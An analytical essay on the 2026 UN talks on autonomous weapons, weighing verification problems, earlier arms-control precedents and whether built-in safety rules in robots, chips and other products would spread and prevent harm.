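In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to prepare the contents of an agreement that might or might not become a treaty. The United Nations (2025) gives the mandate's wording as "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, although the official date is 4 September. The states did not publish the text when they adopted it, as Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026) reported. It is not binding.

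#### Which weapons count

The group defined the weapons by what they can do. In a United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition, In den Bosch explains that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. A system counts if it can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even if its army normally flew it by remote control.

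An exception covers weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", almost the same phrase that causes problems in the Pentagon's directive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wanted the wording "group of specific targets", as did Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh. Pakistan feared that an army could describe a group by its appearance, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, and let the machine select the people who fit. OhmyNews gives the example of a farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool.

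The original wording remained. The chair, In den Bosch, said for the record that the exception covers only a group that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses from a whole category of targets is still an autonomous weapon. This answers Pakistan's worry fairly well, but a chair's spoken explanation has less weight than the text.

#### A duty on commanders

According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the August draft's central prohibition was on using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as *international humanitarian law* requires. This body of law, also called the laws of war, requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Human Rights Watch says that the final text still restricts systems that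 cannot comply with this law. That adds little to existing law, which already bans indiscriminate attacks with any weapon.

Autonomous weapons that can comply with the law remain lawful if people keep control and exercise judgment, states review new weapons and reduce their risks, and someone is accountable for what the weapons do.

The August draft also came close to requiring limits built into the machine itself. It called for the weapon to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and for its makers to test it in realistic and varied conditions. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and lists what was removed.

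| Subject | Earlier drafts | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Applicable law | All international law | International humanitarian law only |
| Human role | "Human judgment and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

In a United Nations transcript of the debate, one delegate gives a reason for caution about such terms, saying that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings and that a system only has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. That is a reason to define the words carefully, but it does not explain why the group removed every reference to design.

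The change in word order led to a useful argument. The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control" first, while Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred "judgment" first. Egypt's delegate warned that if "control" came first, a state might claim to have complied just by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland and Norway then secured an extra sentence saying that, however an army exercises control, people must judge which measures the law requires and "implement such measures in practice". For example, a commander might restrict a drone to a small area for a short time.

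Unlike Asimov's laws, which are built into the robot, the sentence makes the people giving orders responsible, whatever the robot contains. An army could meet its duty by building in a limit on where or how long the robot can operate, but the agreed elements don't require this.

The chair called the result "monumental", and the group had at least agreed on a definition after failing to for a decade. France supported the text but listed subjects missing from it, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. They included the three subjects that matter most for a rule inside a machine: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, and the technical details of testing.

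The ICRC had also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for other autonomous weapons to be limited to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The August draft included neither. Tanks and warships remain military objects, whereas a bus can be a lawful target in the morning, when it is carrying soldiers, and be full of civilians by the afternoon.

### The November conference

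The CCW holds a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting.

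Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, in the debate. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state backed the objection. The states met in private for much of the week and never got to reviewing how well members were following the existing protocols.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for a group that advocates a treaty, and part of his account comes from conversations in the corridors, but he gives the proposal's wording at each stage.

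1. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish in one year.
2. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about two on Saturday morning the text still said "negotiate", and still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
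5. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. An expert group will write it and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said states would decide at the end whether to make the text binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

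Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both statements are accurate, but the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, so Russia can object to a binding protocol then, as it objected to a verb in November.

#### Where the main powers stand

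Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while American officials had looked for a text everyone could accept. The United States had proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to write.

China's position is harder to determine. It told the September meeting that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention, and Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But it abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted on the subject in October. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A working paper that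 China submitted in 2022 may partly explain this. It said that unacceptable weapons were those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they are running. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and give up very little.

News reports disagree about whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. IBTimes UK puts them among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for such rules, while Antena 3 includes them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. In September, France itself took a position between the two, saying that the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it was ready to accept something else if others disagreed.

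The October resolution, which called for negotiations, passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. In December 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed an earlier, less demanding resolution on these weapons. The General Assembly votes by majority, so no state could block the October resolution, but the resolution cannot oblige any state to negotiate. Governments could therefore vote for it without accepting any limits, and fewer than 163 would accept a treaty that restricted their own forces.

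### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines. India was concerned that rules might stigmatise a new technology or hinder legitimate research, and it asked other countries to remember that states face different threats.

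The claim about existing law is partly right. A commander who sends a robot to shoot civilians commits a war crime, whatever software the robot runs. A new treaty would matter most where it prohibited something now legal, such as an autonomous weapon that hunts enemy soldiers and correctly recognises them. The ICRC wanted that prohibition, but the September text does not include it.

The case for specific duties starts with the commander's uncertainty. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. That makes it hard to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain, as the law requires for each attack. The ICRC doubts that there are many realistic battles in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of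 breaking the law, partly because the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. If commanders had a duty to restrict the weapon to a certain area, period or type of target, they would have a definite rule to follow, and a court could later examine whether they had followed it.

Supporters also argue that time is short. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urges states to act before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". It is uncertain how much time is left. Human Rights Watch mentions growing reports that armies already use them, but Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* notes that at a press conference in August the UN and the ICRC could not confirm any use. Many weapons in Ukraine and the Middle East use AI to find targets,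 and an outsider usually cannot tell whether a person approved the strike.

Critics of treaties also say that a ban binds only the states that obey it, which is the same objection raised against a built-in robot law. Shortly before the conference, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", although he was not talking about autonomous weapons.

Russia's conduct doesn't fit that argument well. If Russia expected to sign a treaty and ignore it without consequences, it would gain from one, because its law-abiding opponents would give up useful weapons. Instead, it spent a night arguing over the word "negotiate". It apparently expects even a treaty it dislikes to have some effect, perhaps by embarrassing it or by influencing the countries that sell it parts. It may also object to foreigners setting rules for its army. Neither explanation makes Russia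 likely to comply, but both suggest that a treaty can put pressure on a state that doesn't respect it.

### What an inspector could check

Two states that distrust each other would each want proof that the other was keeping an agreement. Arms-control treaties have usually provided it by limiting things inspectors can see. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's missiles and warheads until 2020. Inspectors would learn much less by counting robots, because two drones that look the same may differ only in whether their software requires an operator's command before attacking.

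Inspectors could compare the software on a drone with an approved program by using a digital fingerprint, as a signature check does. Nobody could check a whole army, but a random sample can be enough to detect a violation. Suppose 100 of a state's 10,000 drones contain a forbidden program. Inspectors who examine 100 drones at random have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that contains it. If they examine 300, the chance rises to 95%.

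This calculation assumes that the state cannot change the drones before the inspection. With a day's warning, it can load the approved program onto all 10,000, so that even a check of every drone would find nothing, and then reload the forbidden program when the inspectors leave. A missile is much harder to hide or replace overnight. A sealed memory chip would make the switch harder, but the state that makes the drone also makes the chip, and could build in a second program that the fingerprint did not cover.

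Someone also has to verify that the approved program does what its owner says, by reading it or testing it thoroughly. Armies are reluctant to allow this, because anyone who learns how a drone recognises a tank could also work out how to disguise one. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

Defining the weapons by capability means that any drone with an autonomous mode counts, so inspectors do not have to find out which mode an army uses. But an update could add that mode to almost any drone with a camera and a good enough computer, including many civilian drones. The September text also permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, so finding one would not prove a violation. According to Reaching Critical Will, the draft that experts discussed in January would even have let states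 develop prohibited systems for training and for designing countermeasures.

Evidence from the battlefield may be more useful than inspections. If a drone keeps manoeuvring towards moving vehicles after jamming has cut its radio link, it is probably guiding itself. Even then, a person may have chosen the target before the link failed. The weapon's records could settle this, but the army that owns it would have to keep them honestly and hand them over.

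The states set up no inspections in September. Türkiye understood the text to leave the legal review of weapons to each state, according to its own obligations. The United States suggested that governments voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons, and India made a similar proposal. Such exchanges could build some trust between states that already want to comply, but a state that intended to cheat could describe its procedures just as well as they could.

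### Blinding lasers

Earlier weapons treaties give some idea of how long a common rule might last. In October 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. The United States and China had both been developing such weapons, and a Chinese company had displayed one for sale that year. Both countries later joined the protocol, as did Russia. The protocol has lasted 31 years, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. However, states agreed to the ban before any army had used these lasers widely.

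Supporters of a rule on autonomous weapons like this example because it shows that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance. It was also an unusually easy case. Armies kept the lasers they most wanted, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, as well as *dazzlers*, which interfere with sight temporarily. The protocol does not cover blindness that these lasers cause by accident. Armies also had plenty of other ways to put a soldier out of action. Because they gave up so little, the ban's survival does not show how firmly they would keep to one that required them to give up more.

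The protocol has no inspectors either, and a powerful rangefinder can blind someone as surely as a weapon designed to do it. The difference between them is what their designers intended, which is the test that the September group rejected for autonomous weapons. States seem to have tolerated this weakness because few of them had much to gain from exploiting it.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

Anti-personnel mines were more valuable to armies. CCW members tightened the convention's mine protocol in 1996 but did not ban the mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. They adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December. It prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states have joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. The treaty's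 supporters could go ahead without them because they needed only a coalition large enough to be worth joining.

An anti-personnel mine explodes because of the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and the ICRC used the same three words in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The mine ban treaty also has a version of the software problem, because states accepted a rule that allows or forbids the same object depending on how it is set off. The Claymore, a small box that fires steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier sets it off by hand and illegal with a tripwire. But a tripwire, unlike software, is visible, and members could count the mines they destroyed.

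Five members have now left. Each withdrawal took effect six months after the state gave notice.

| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, and they gave similar reasons. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Russia, which never joined the treaty, had laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Al-Monitor (2026) described the withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

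Ukraine went further while it was at war. Under the treaty, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several other members objected that the treaty does not allow this. The clause was meant to keep the rule in force during a war, but it did not stop Ukraine, which believed it was fighting for survival.

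Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable. The five countries that left are a small share of the membership. Finland and Poland, which joined in 2012, had been members for more than ten years, and the Baltic states for about twenty. Still, the countries that left were the ones most likely to need mines, and a rule offers limited protection in war if members follow it only until they expect to fight.

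Autonomous weapons are probably more like mines than blinding lasers. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is much more useful than one that cannot. A government facing invasion would give up a large military advantage by refusing to use autonomous weapons, especially if the invader had never signed the treaty.

States could also return to unrestricted robots more quickly than to mines. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty, so it had to make or buy new ones before its withdrawal had much practical effect. A state that had agreed to limit its robots' software could remove the limit from a whole fleet with one update, perhaps before its six months' notice had run out. States could slow this by agreeing to put the limit in hardware, but they would first have to put rules on design back into the text.

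## What a built-in rule achieves when some robots lack it

A built-in safety rule can prevent harm by the robots that contain it, even if rival builders leave it out of theirs. If a state at war deleted the rule from its army's robots, a robot unloading lorries in another country would still stop when somebody walked in front of it. How much harm the rule prevents depends largely on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate, and on how much effort people put into causing it.

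### Accidents, casual misuse and determined misuse

An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, such as when a robot arm crushes a worker who reached in to clear a jam. *Casual misuse* is harm caused by somebody who uses a robot recklessly or spitefully but with little effort, such as a pilot who flies a drone over a wildfire to film it. *Determined misuse* is harm caused by somebody prepared to spend time, money or skill to cause it, such as an army that orders armed robots.

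Suppose that robots without the rule would cause 100 units of harm a year, and that the rule prevents 80% of the harm from accidents, 50% of the harm from casual misuse and none of the harm from determined misuse. The table applies these invented figures to two settings.

| | Prevented | Setting 1: harm without the rule | Setting 1: harm avoided | Setting 2: harm without the rule | Setting 2: harm avoided |
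|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 80% | 70 | 56 | 5 | 4 |
| Casual misuse | 50% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Determined misuse | 0% | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 66 | 100 | 6.5 |

The rule works equally well in both settings but avoids about ten times as much harm in the first, where most harm is accidental.

These figures assume that every robot likely to cause an accident has the rule. If only half of them had it, and those robots were otherwise typical, the rule would prevent 28 units of accidental harm in the first setting instead of 56. The benefit falls in proportion to the share of robots with the rule because the victim of an accident doesn't choose the robot. An attacker can pick a robot without the rule, and may need only one. Casual misuse is harder to predict, since a careless person will use whatever robot is at hand, but a spiteful person may look for one without the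 rule.

Where determined misuse causes most of the harm, even a small reduction in it matters. If the rule stopped 10% of determined misuse in the second setting, it would prevent another 9 units of harm, more than it prevents from accidents and casual misuse together. It might do this by delaying attackers or forcing them to pay for skilled help. But somebody who cannot use a robot may use a rifle or a bomb instead, so total harm may fall by less than harm from robots does.

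### What injury records show about the shares

Factories have the longest records. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national register of deaths at work and found 41 that involved robots, or about 1.6 a year. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. Layne describes no deliberate attack.

The true number is probably higher, because he found cases by searching short descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". There is also no agreed definition of a robot. The same government institute had earlier counted 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to the safety magazine ISHN.

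Non-fatal injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents that caused 93 injuries in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Lee, Shin and Lim's *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (2021) covers 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. In just over half, the robot trapped or crushed part of the worker's body.

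Almost all the harm in these records seems to be accidental, so factories are close to the first setting. But the researchers were looking for workplace accidents and might have missed an attack that appeared only in police files.

#### How many accidents a rule could prevent

The invented figure of 80% may be too high for the robots in these records. At least 24 of the 41 American deaths happened during maintenance, when people work inside the barriers that normally keep them away from the machine. In one case Layne cites, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. A rule that stops the robot near people would help in such cases only if it still worked during maintenance.

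As a pessimistic case, suppose the rule would have prevented none of the 24 deaths during maintenance and 80% of the other 17. It would then have prevented about 14 of the 41 deaths, or a third. If it prevents only a third of accidents, the total avoided in the first setting falls from 66 units to about 33, which is still a large benefit.

The Korean study gives some reason to expect more. Lee and colleagues traced 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. People also removed foreign objects without stopping the robot properly. A rule that halts the robot whenever a hand comes too close would protect a worker who forgets or ignores the procedure. Such a rule needs good sensors, and the American study of severe injuries recommends systems that can detect individual hands and feet.

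People may also take more risks around a robot they believe is safe. If workers spent twice as much time close to robots because of the rule, accidental harm in the first setting might double from 70 to 140 units before subtracting the accidents the rule prevents. A rule that prevents 80% of accidents would reduce that to 28 units, still well below the original 70. Exposure would have to rise fivefold to cancel the benefit.

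#### Drones in Ukraine

War is much closer to the second setting. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026, according to United Nations figures in Farge's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). That was about 30% of the civilian casualties the UN recorded, and the death toll had nearly doubled from 218 a year earlier. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reported that such drones had killed at least 395 civilians from the invasion in February 2022 until April 2025, so they killed more civilians in six months of 2026 than in the first three years of the war.

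The share of civilian casualties caused by short-range drones varies from month to month. In October 2026 these drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026), a Bulgarian report on the UN's monthly update. This was only 19% of that month's casualties, because long-range missiles and drones caused more than half, as Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) reports. Even if every short-range drone had a perfect safety rule, the armies would still have missiles and glide bombs.

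Both sides deny targeting civilians. If that were true, some of these deaths would be accidents in the sense that the operator meant to hit a soldier or a military vehicle. An army might accept a rule that reduced such mistakes, but not the First Law, because the operator still meant the drone to kill somebody.

The American factory figures and the Ukrainian war figures are not a fair sample of all harm from robots. They cover different countries, periods and machines, and the UN figures leave out soldiers. Neither set measures casual misuse, much of which injures nobody and may never appear in official records, so the 20 units in the first setting remain a guess.

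Counting factory and battlefield deaths together would also be misleading. Deaths in war would make up nearly all of the total, so the rule would appear almost worthless, though it would protect factory workers just as well. It makes more sense to judge a rule separately in each place where people want to use it.

### When makers have adopted a built-in rule

The benefit also depends on how many robots have the rule. Makers of other products have faced a similar choice, and adoption has ranged from wide to almost none.

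| Rule | Who makes the product | Do lawful buyers want the rule gone? | Do rivals gain by omitting it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers and image software refuse banknotes | A fairly small number of large companies | Very few do | Hardly | Leading companies adopted it voluntarily |
| Nuclear weapons need a code | A few governments | American commanders resisted at first | Very little | The US fitted the locks to most weapons outside the navy, over about 14 years |
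| Guns fire only for authorised users | Many companies | Many do, because the gun might fail | Yes | Three models on sale in mid-2026, all from small firms |
| 3D printers refuse gun parts | Many companies, plus people who build their own | Many may, if it blocks lawful work | Yes, where the law does not apply | One US state has passed a law, with rules for sellers still to come |

#### Banknotes

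In the early 1990s central banks began to worry about counterfeiting with colour copiers and scanners, according to Currency News. In May 2000 the heads of the leading central banks authorised a system to stop people counterfeiting with personal computers, according to the website of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now has 36 members.

The system relies on a mark that central banks hide in the artwork of their notes. Software checks an image for the mark and blocks processing if it finds one. It needs no test for whether the user is a criminal and no general definition of money. The central banks made the task easy by designing the mark that the software has to detect.

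They also kept the burden on companies small. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that they gave away the detection code. Adobe built it into the version of its Photoshop image editor released in October 2003. According to the online encyclopedia article *Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group*, some artists and designers complained that it hindered lawful pictures of money. But few customers choose an image editor for its ability to copy banknotes, so a competitor would gain little business by leaving the detection out.

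Outsiders cannot easily tell how close the scheme is to universal. The Federal Reserve would not disclose how many companies used the code, citing confidentiality agreements. A counterfeiter can still look for older equipment or software that lacks the code. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that counterfeiting remains low overall, but banknotes have other protections, so this does not prove that the software is responsible. The same page says that some countries are considering legislation, purchasing preferences and import restrictions. Companies may therefore have expected that governments would impose the rule if companies refused it.

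#### Locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the correct code. American laboratories developed it in the early 1960s, after officials visiting bases in Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft. At one base, a young sentry with a rifle was the only visible sign of American control.

The US military resisted the locks for years. It accepted them partly because locked weapons could be spread more safely among many bases in a crisis, and spreading them out made them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture. But in 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO allies, the defense secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no locks. Fitting locks to the rest took two more years. The navy's weapons at sea went without them because theft was less likely there and radio contact with submarines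 was unreliable.

A built-in lock also achieves little if its users defeat its purpose. The secret code at American missile silos was reportedly set to eight zeros, so anyone who knew this could open the lock.

Rivalry gave nuclear-armed states much less reason to leave locks out of their weapons than it would give them to leave a rule against killing out of their robots. A country can still use locked weapons once its leader releases the code. It is also safer if its enemy's weapons are locked, because a rogue officer or thief on the other side is less likely to start a war. The United States offered information about its locks to other nuclear powers and approached the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets were not interested.

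In Schelling's terms, this rule imposes a small enough burden that a state may gain by adopting it alone. It prevents unauthorised use but leaves the government free to fire, so it offers no protection from a government that has decided to attack.

#### Smart guns

A *smart gun* fires only for its owner or another authorised person. It may identify that person by a fingerprint, a face or a radio tag in a ring. Supporters hope such guns will prevent suicides, accidental shootings by children and crimes with stolen weapons.

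New Jersey tried to spread the technology by law. Under a 2002 act, the first sale of a smart gun anywhere in the United States would have given the state's gun shops 30 months to switch their entire stock to smart guns, The Trace (2023) reported. Gun-rights activists campaigned to keep such guns off the market. When two shops outside New Jersey planned to sell a German model, they faced boycotts and death threats. The gun also reflected poorly on the technology, because a magnet could disable its lock.

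In 2019 the legislature relaxed the law to let shops keep selling ordinary guns if they also stocked an approved smart gun. Kai Kloepfer, head of the smart-gun company Biofire, still refused to submit his product for approval. He said the requirement would annoy the gun shops whose support he wanted. Loretta Weinberg, one of the law's two sponsors, blamed the gun industry's resistance and compared the requirement to laws on seat belts and airbags.

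The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) lists three smart guns on sale by June 2026, priced from about $995 to $3,495. All come from small companies, and no major gun maker has disclosed plans to produce one. Buyers have reason to hesitate, since batteries run out, a sensor may fail in an emergency, and somebody might bypass the electronics. The board also worries that owners will rely on the lock and leave the gun in the open.

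The board sees some evidence that New Jersey's original mandate held the technology back, because the first products arrived at about the time the state relaxed it. The timing alone is weak evidence, since fingerprint and face recognition also improved greatly over those years. The board describes the mandate as repealed, but according to Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, sellers will still have to stock the technology once the state approves a model.

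Legislators regulating robots could repeat New Jersey's mistake. If a law made a rule compulsory for everyone as soon as one company proved that it worked, the other companies would have a reason to prevent that proof. A fixed starting date would not give them that reason.

#### 3D printers

The most recent case is a New York law on 3D printers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. The votes were 39 to 22 in the Senate and 93 to 47 in the Assembly, according to *New York* (2026) by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. Everytown, which supported the law, says in *NEW YORK SHUTS DOWN THE ‘PLASTIC PIPELINE’* (2026) that New York is the first state to require such technology.

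A 3D printer sold in New York will have to compare each design with a library of gun blueprints and refuse the job if its software detects a gun part. Sellers do not have to comply until the state has written detailed rules, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*. California was debating its own bill, AB 2047, in 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. It is too early to say how well either approach would work.

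The digital-rights group EFF argues that the required software cannot reliably tell which designs would produce a gun. This is a serious objection, because gun parts lack the hidden marks that banknotes carry, and many are tubes, springs and brackets like those in harmless machines. Software strict enough to catch them will also block lawful work in the schools, libraries, hospitals and small businesses that Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* lists among the users affected, while more lenient software will miss gun parts.

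EFF also points out that someone who wants to print a gun illegally can build a printer from widely available equipment. This is similar to the objection about robots, and both overlook people who wouldn't build their own machine. A skilled builder can avoid the rule, but a teenager using the family printer may give up. The law's value depends on how many people are like the teenager and how much lawful printing it blocks.

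### Which robot rules could spread

Banknote detection spread because it needed fairly few large companies to cooperate, cost them little, and didn't drive away customers. Banknotes were also easy to recognise. A robot rule does not need all of these advantages, but the more it lacks, the more it will depend on enforcement.

The force a factory or warehouse robot applies is easy to measure, and a maker that left out a force limit would attract few customers, because employers want fewer injuries. Although there are many makers, common standards have already spread similar safeguards to several countries.

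An army may also want a lock on its armed robots, so that a captured robot will not fire for the enemy. Such a lock would resemble the code needed to arm a nuclear weapon. Even hostile states could adopt it, because each would want it for its own robots. Soldiers would accept it only if it worked quickly and almost never failed, since a robot may have only seconds to respond to an attack.

An infantry robot with a First Law is like a smart gun, but harder to sell. A smart gun will still fire for its owner, whereas the robot will not shoot people for anyone, so a rival that left out the rule would win the order.

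A rule that a civilian robot must not carry a weapon is closest to the printer law. Most buyers do not want to arm their robots and would not object to the rule in principle. However, robots cannot yet recognise weapons reliably, and if a robot refused too many ordinary loads, lawful customers would start looking for one without the rule.

Designers could try to copy the banknote system by marking things that robots must not harm. A warehouse could give its workers jackets with a pattern that every robot's camera detects, and hospitals could display another pattern. The jackets could work well against accidents, because the workers and the employer both want the system to succeed. In war, a soldier could wear the same jacket to stop enemy robots from attacking. Armies would then have a reason to make their robots ignore the mark, and civilians without a mark would be unprotected either way.

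A rule for humanoids could spread through manufacturers in China, which made nearly all of the humanoids shipped in 2025. But anyone with a workshop and the right parts can build a drone or a wheeled robot. A government could reach those builders only through the parts they use.

### Controls in chips and other components

Thousands of people can assemble a robot, but far fewer companies can make an advanced chip. Many robot makers, including Unitree and Boston Dynamics, use computers from the American chip company Nvidia. If a government required a chip's designer to build a control into it, every robot that used the chip would have the control, even if the robot's builder opposed it.

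Most proposals of this kind concern chips in data centres, not robots. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that American officials could detect smuggling. The same idea could extend to robots, but each component in a robot receives only some of the relevant information.

| Component | What it could check | Rule it could enforce | What it would miss |
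|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Whether somebody has signed the software, and roughly where the chip is | Run only approved AI models, or only in approved countries | A gun with its own controls |
| Motor controller | Electric current and speed | A cap on force or speed | A light pull on a trigger |
| Satellite-navigation receiver | Position | Stay out of forbidden zones | What the robot does elsewhere |
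| Camera with a built-in processor | Patterns in the image | Stop near a marked person or object | People without the mark |

A motor controller is a good place for a force cap because every command to move the robot's arm has to pass through it, even if someone replaces the robot's main computer. A scarce part that does no computing, such as a precision gear or a magnet, cannot contain such a rule, so its supplier can only refuse to sell it.

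Many armed robots also don't need an advanced chip. A gun turret that a soldier aims through a camera needs a motor, a radio link and an inexpensive processor, so controls in advanced chips would do little about most of the remotely operated weapons now in use. They would have more effect on robots that find and choose their own targets, but even those may not need the most powerful chips.

#### Who would hold the key

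A control that checks signatures needs somebody to sign the approved software. If the chip designer holds the secret key, it can change the rule in robots that other companies built. The designer's government may be able to order such a change, as it could order one from a robot maker.

A stronger version would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a new signed licence. This could disable a stolen or smuggled robot within weeks, but it would also stop a lawful robot that had been out of contact for too long. The key used to sign licences would become a very valuable target, because anyone who stole it could license forbidden robots everywhere.

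Several parties could share the power to sign. Early nuclear locks allowed the code to be split between two people, so that neither could unlock the weapon alone. A robot licence could require signatures from any three of five countries. No country could then disable the robots alone, and an urgent repair could go ahead even if two countries refused to sign. But three allies could still act against the other two, and rival governments would have to agree on which five countries to include.

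#### Substitute suppliers, privacy and abuse

Buyers who distrust the control can look for another supplier. Chinese companies already make their own robot processors, and a foreign army would have a strong reason to buy processors without an American control. Rival chip makers could advertise that theirs don't have it. Banknote detection created no comparable demand for machines without it, because hardly any lawful customer wanted to copy money.

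A substitute can be useful even if it is worse than the original. It may use more power or process images more slowly, and developers may have to rewrite their software for it. These drawbacks could delay a small armed group, and where determined misuse is the main problem, even a delay would prevent some harm. A state with a large chip industry could overcome them more easily, and the control might encourage it to develop that industry faster.

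Location checks also raise a privacy problem. A home robot moves with the household and may have cameras and microphones, so regular reports of its position could reveal a lot about the people who live there. Engineers could limit this by having the chip confirm only that it was in a permitted country, but the owner would still have to trust that the chip sent nothing more.

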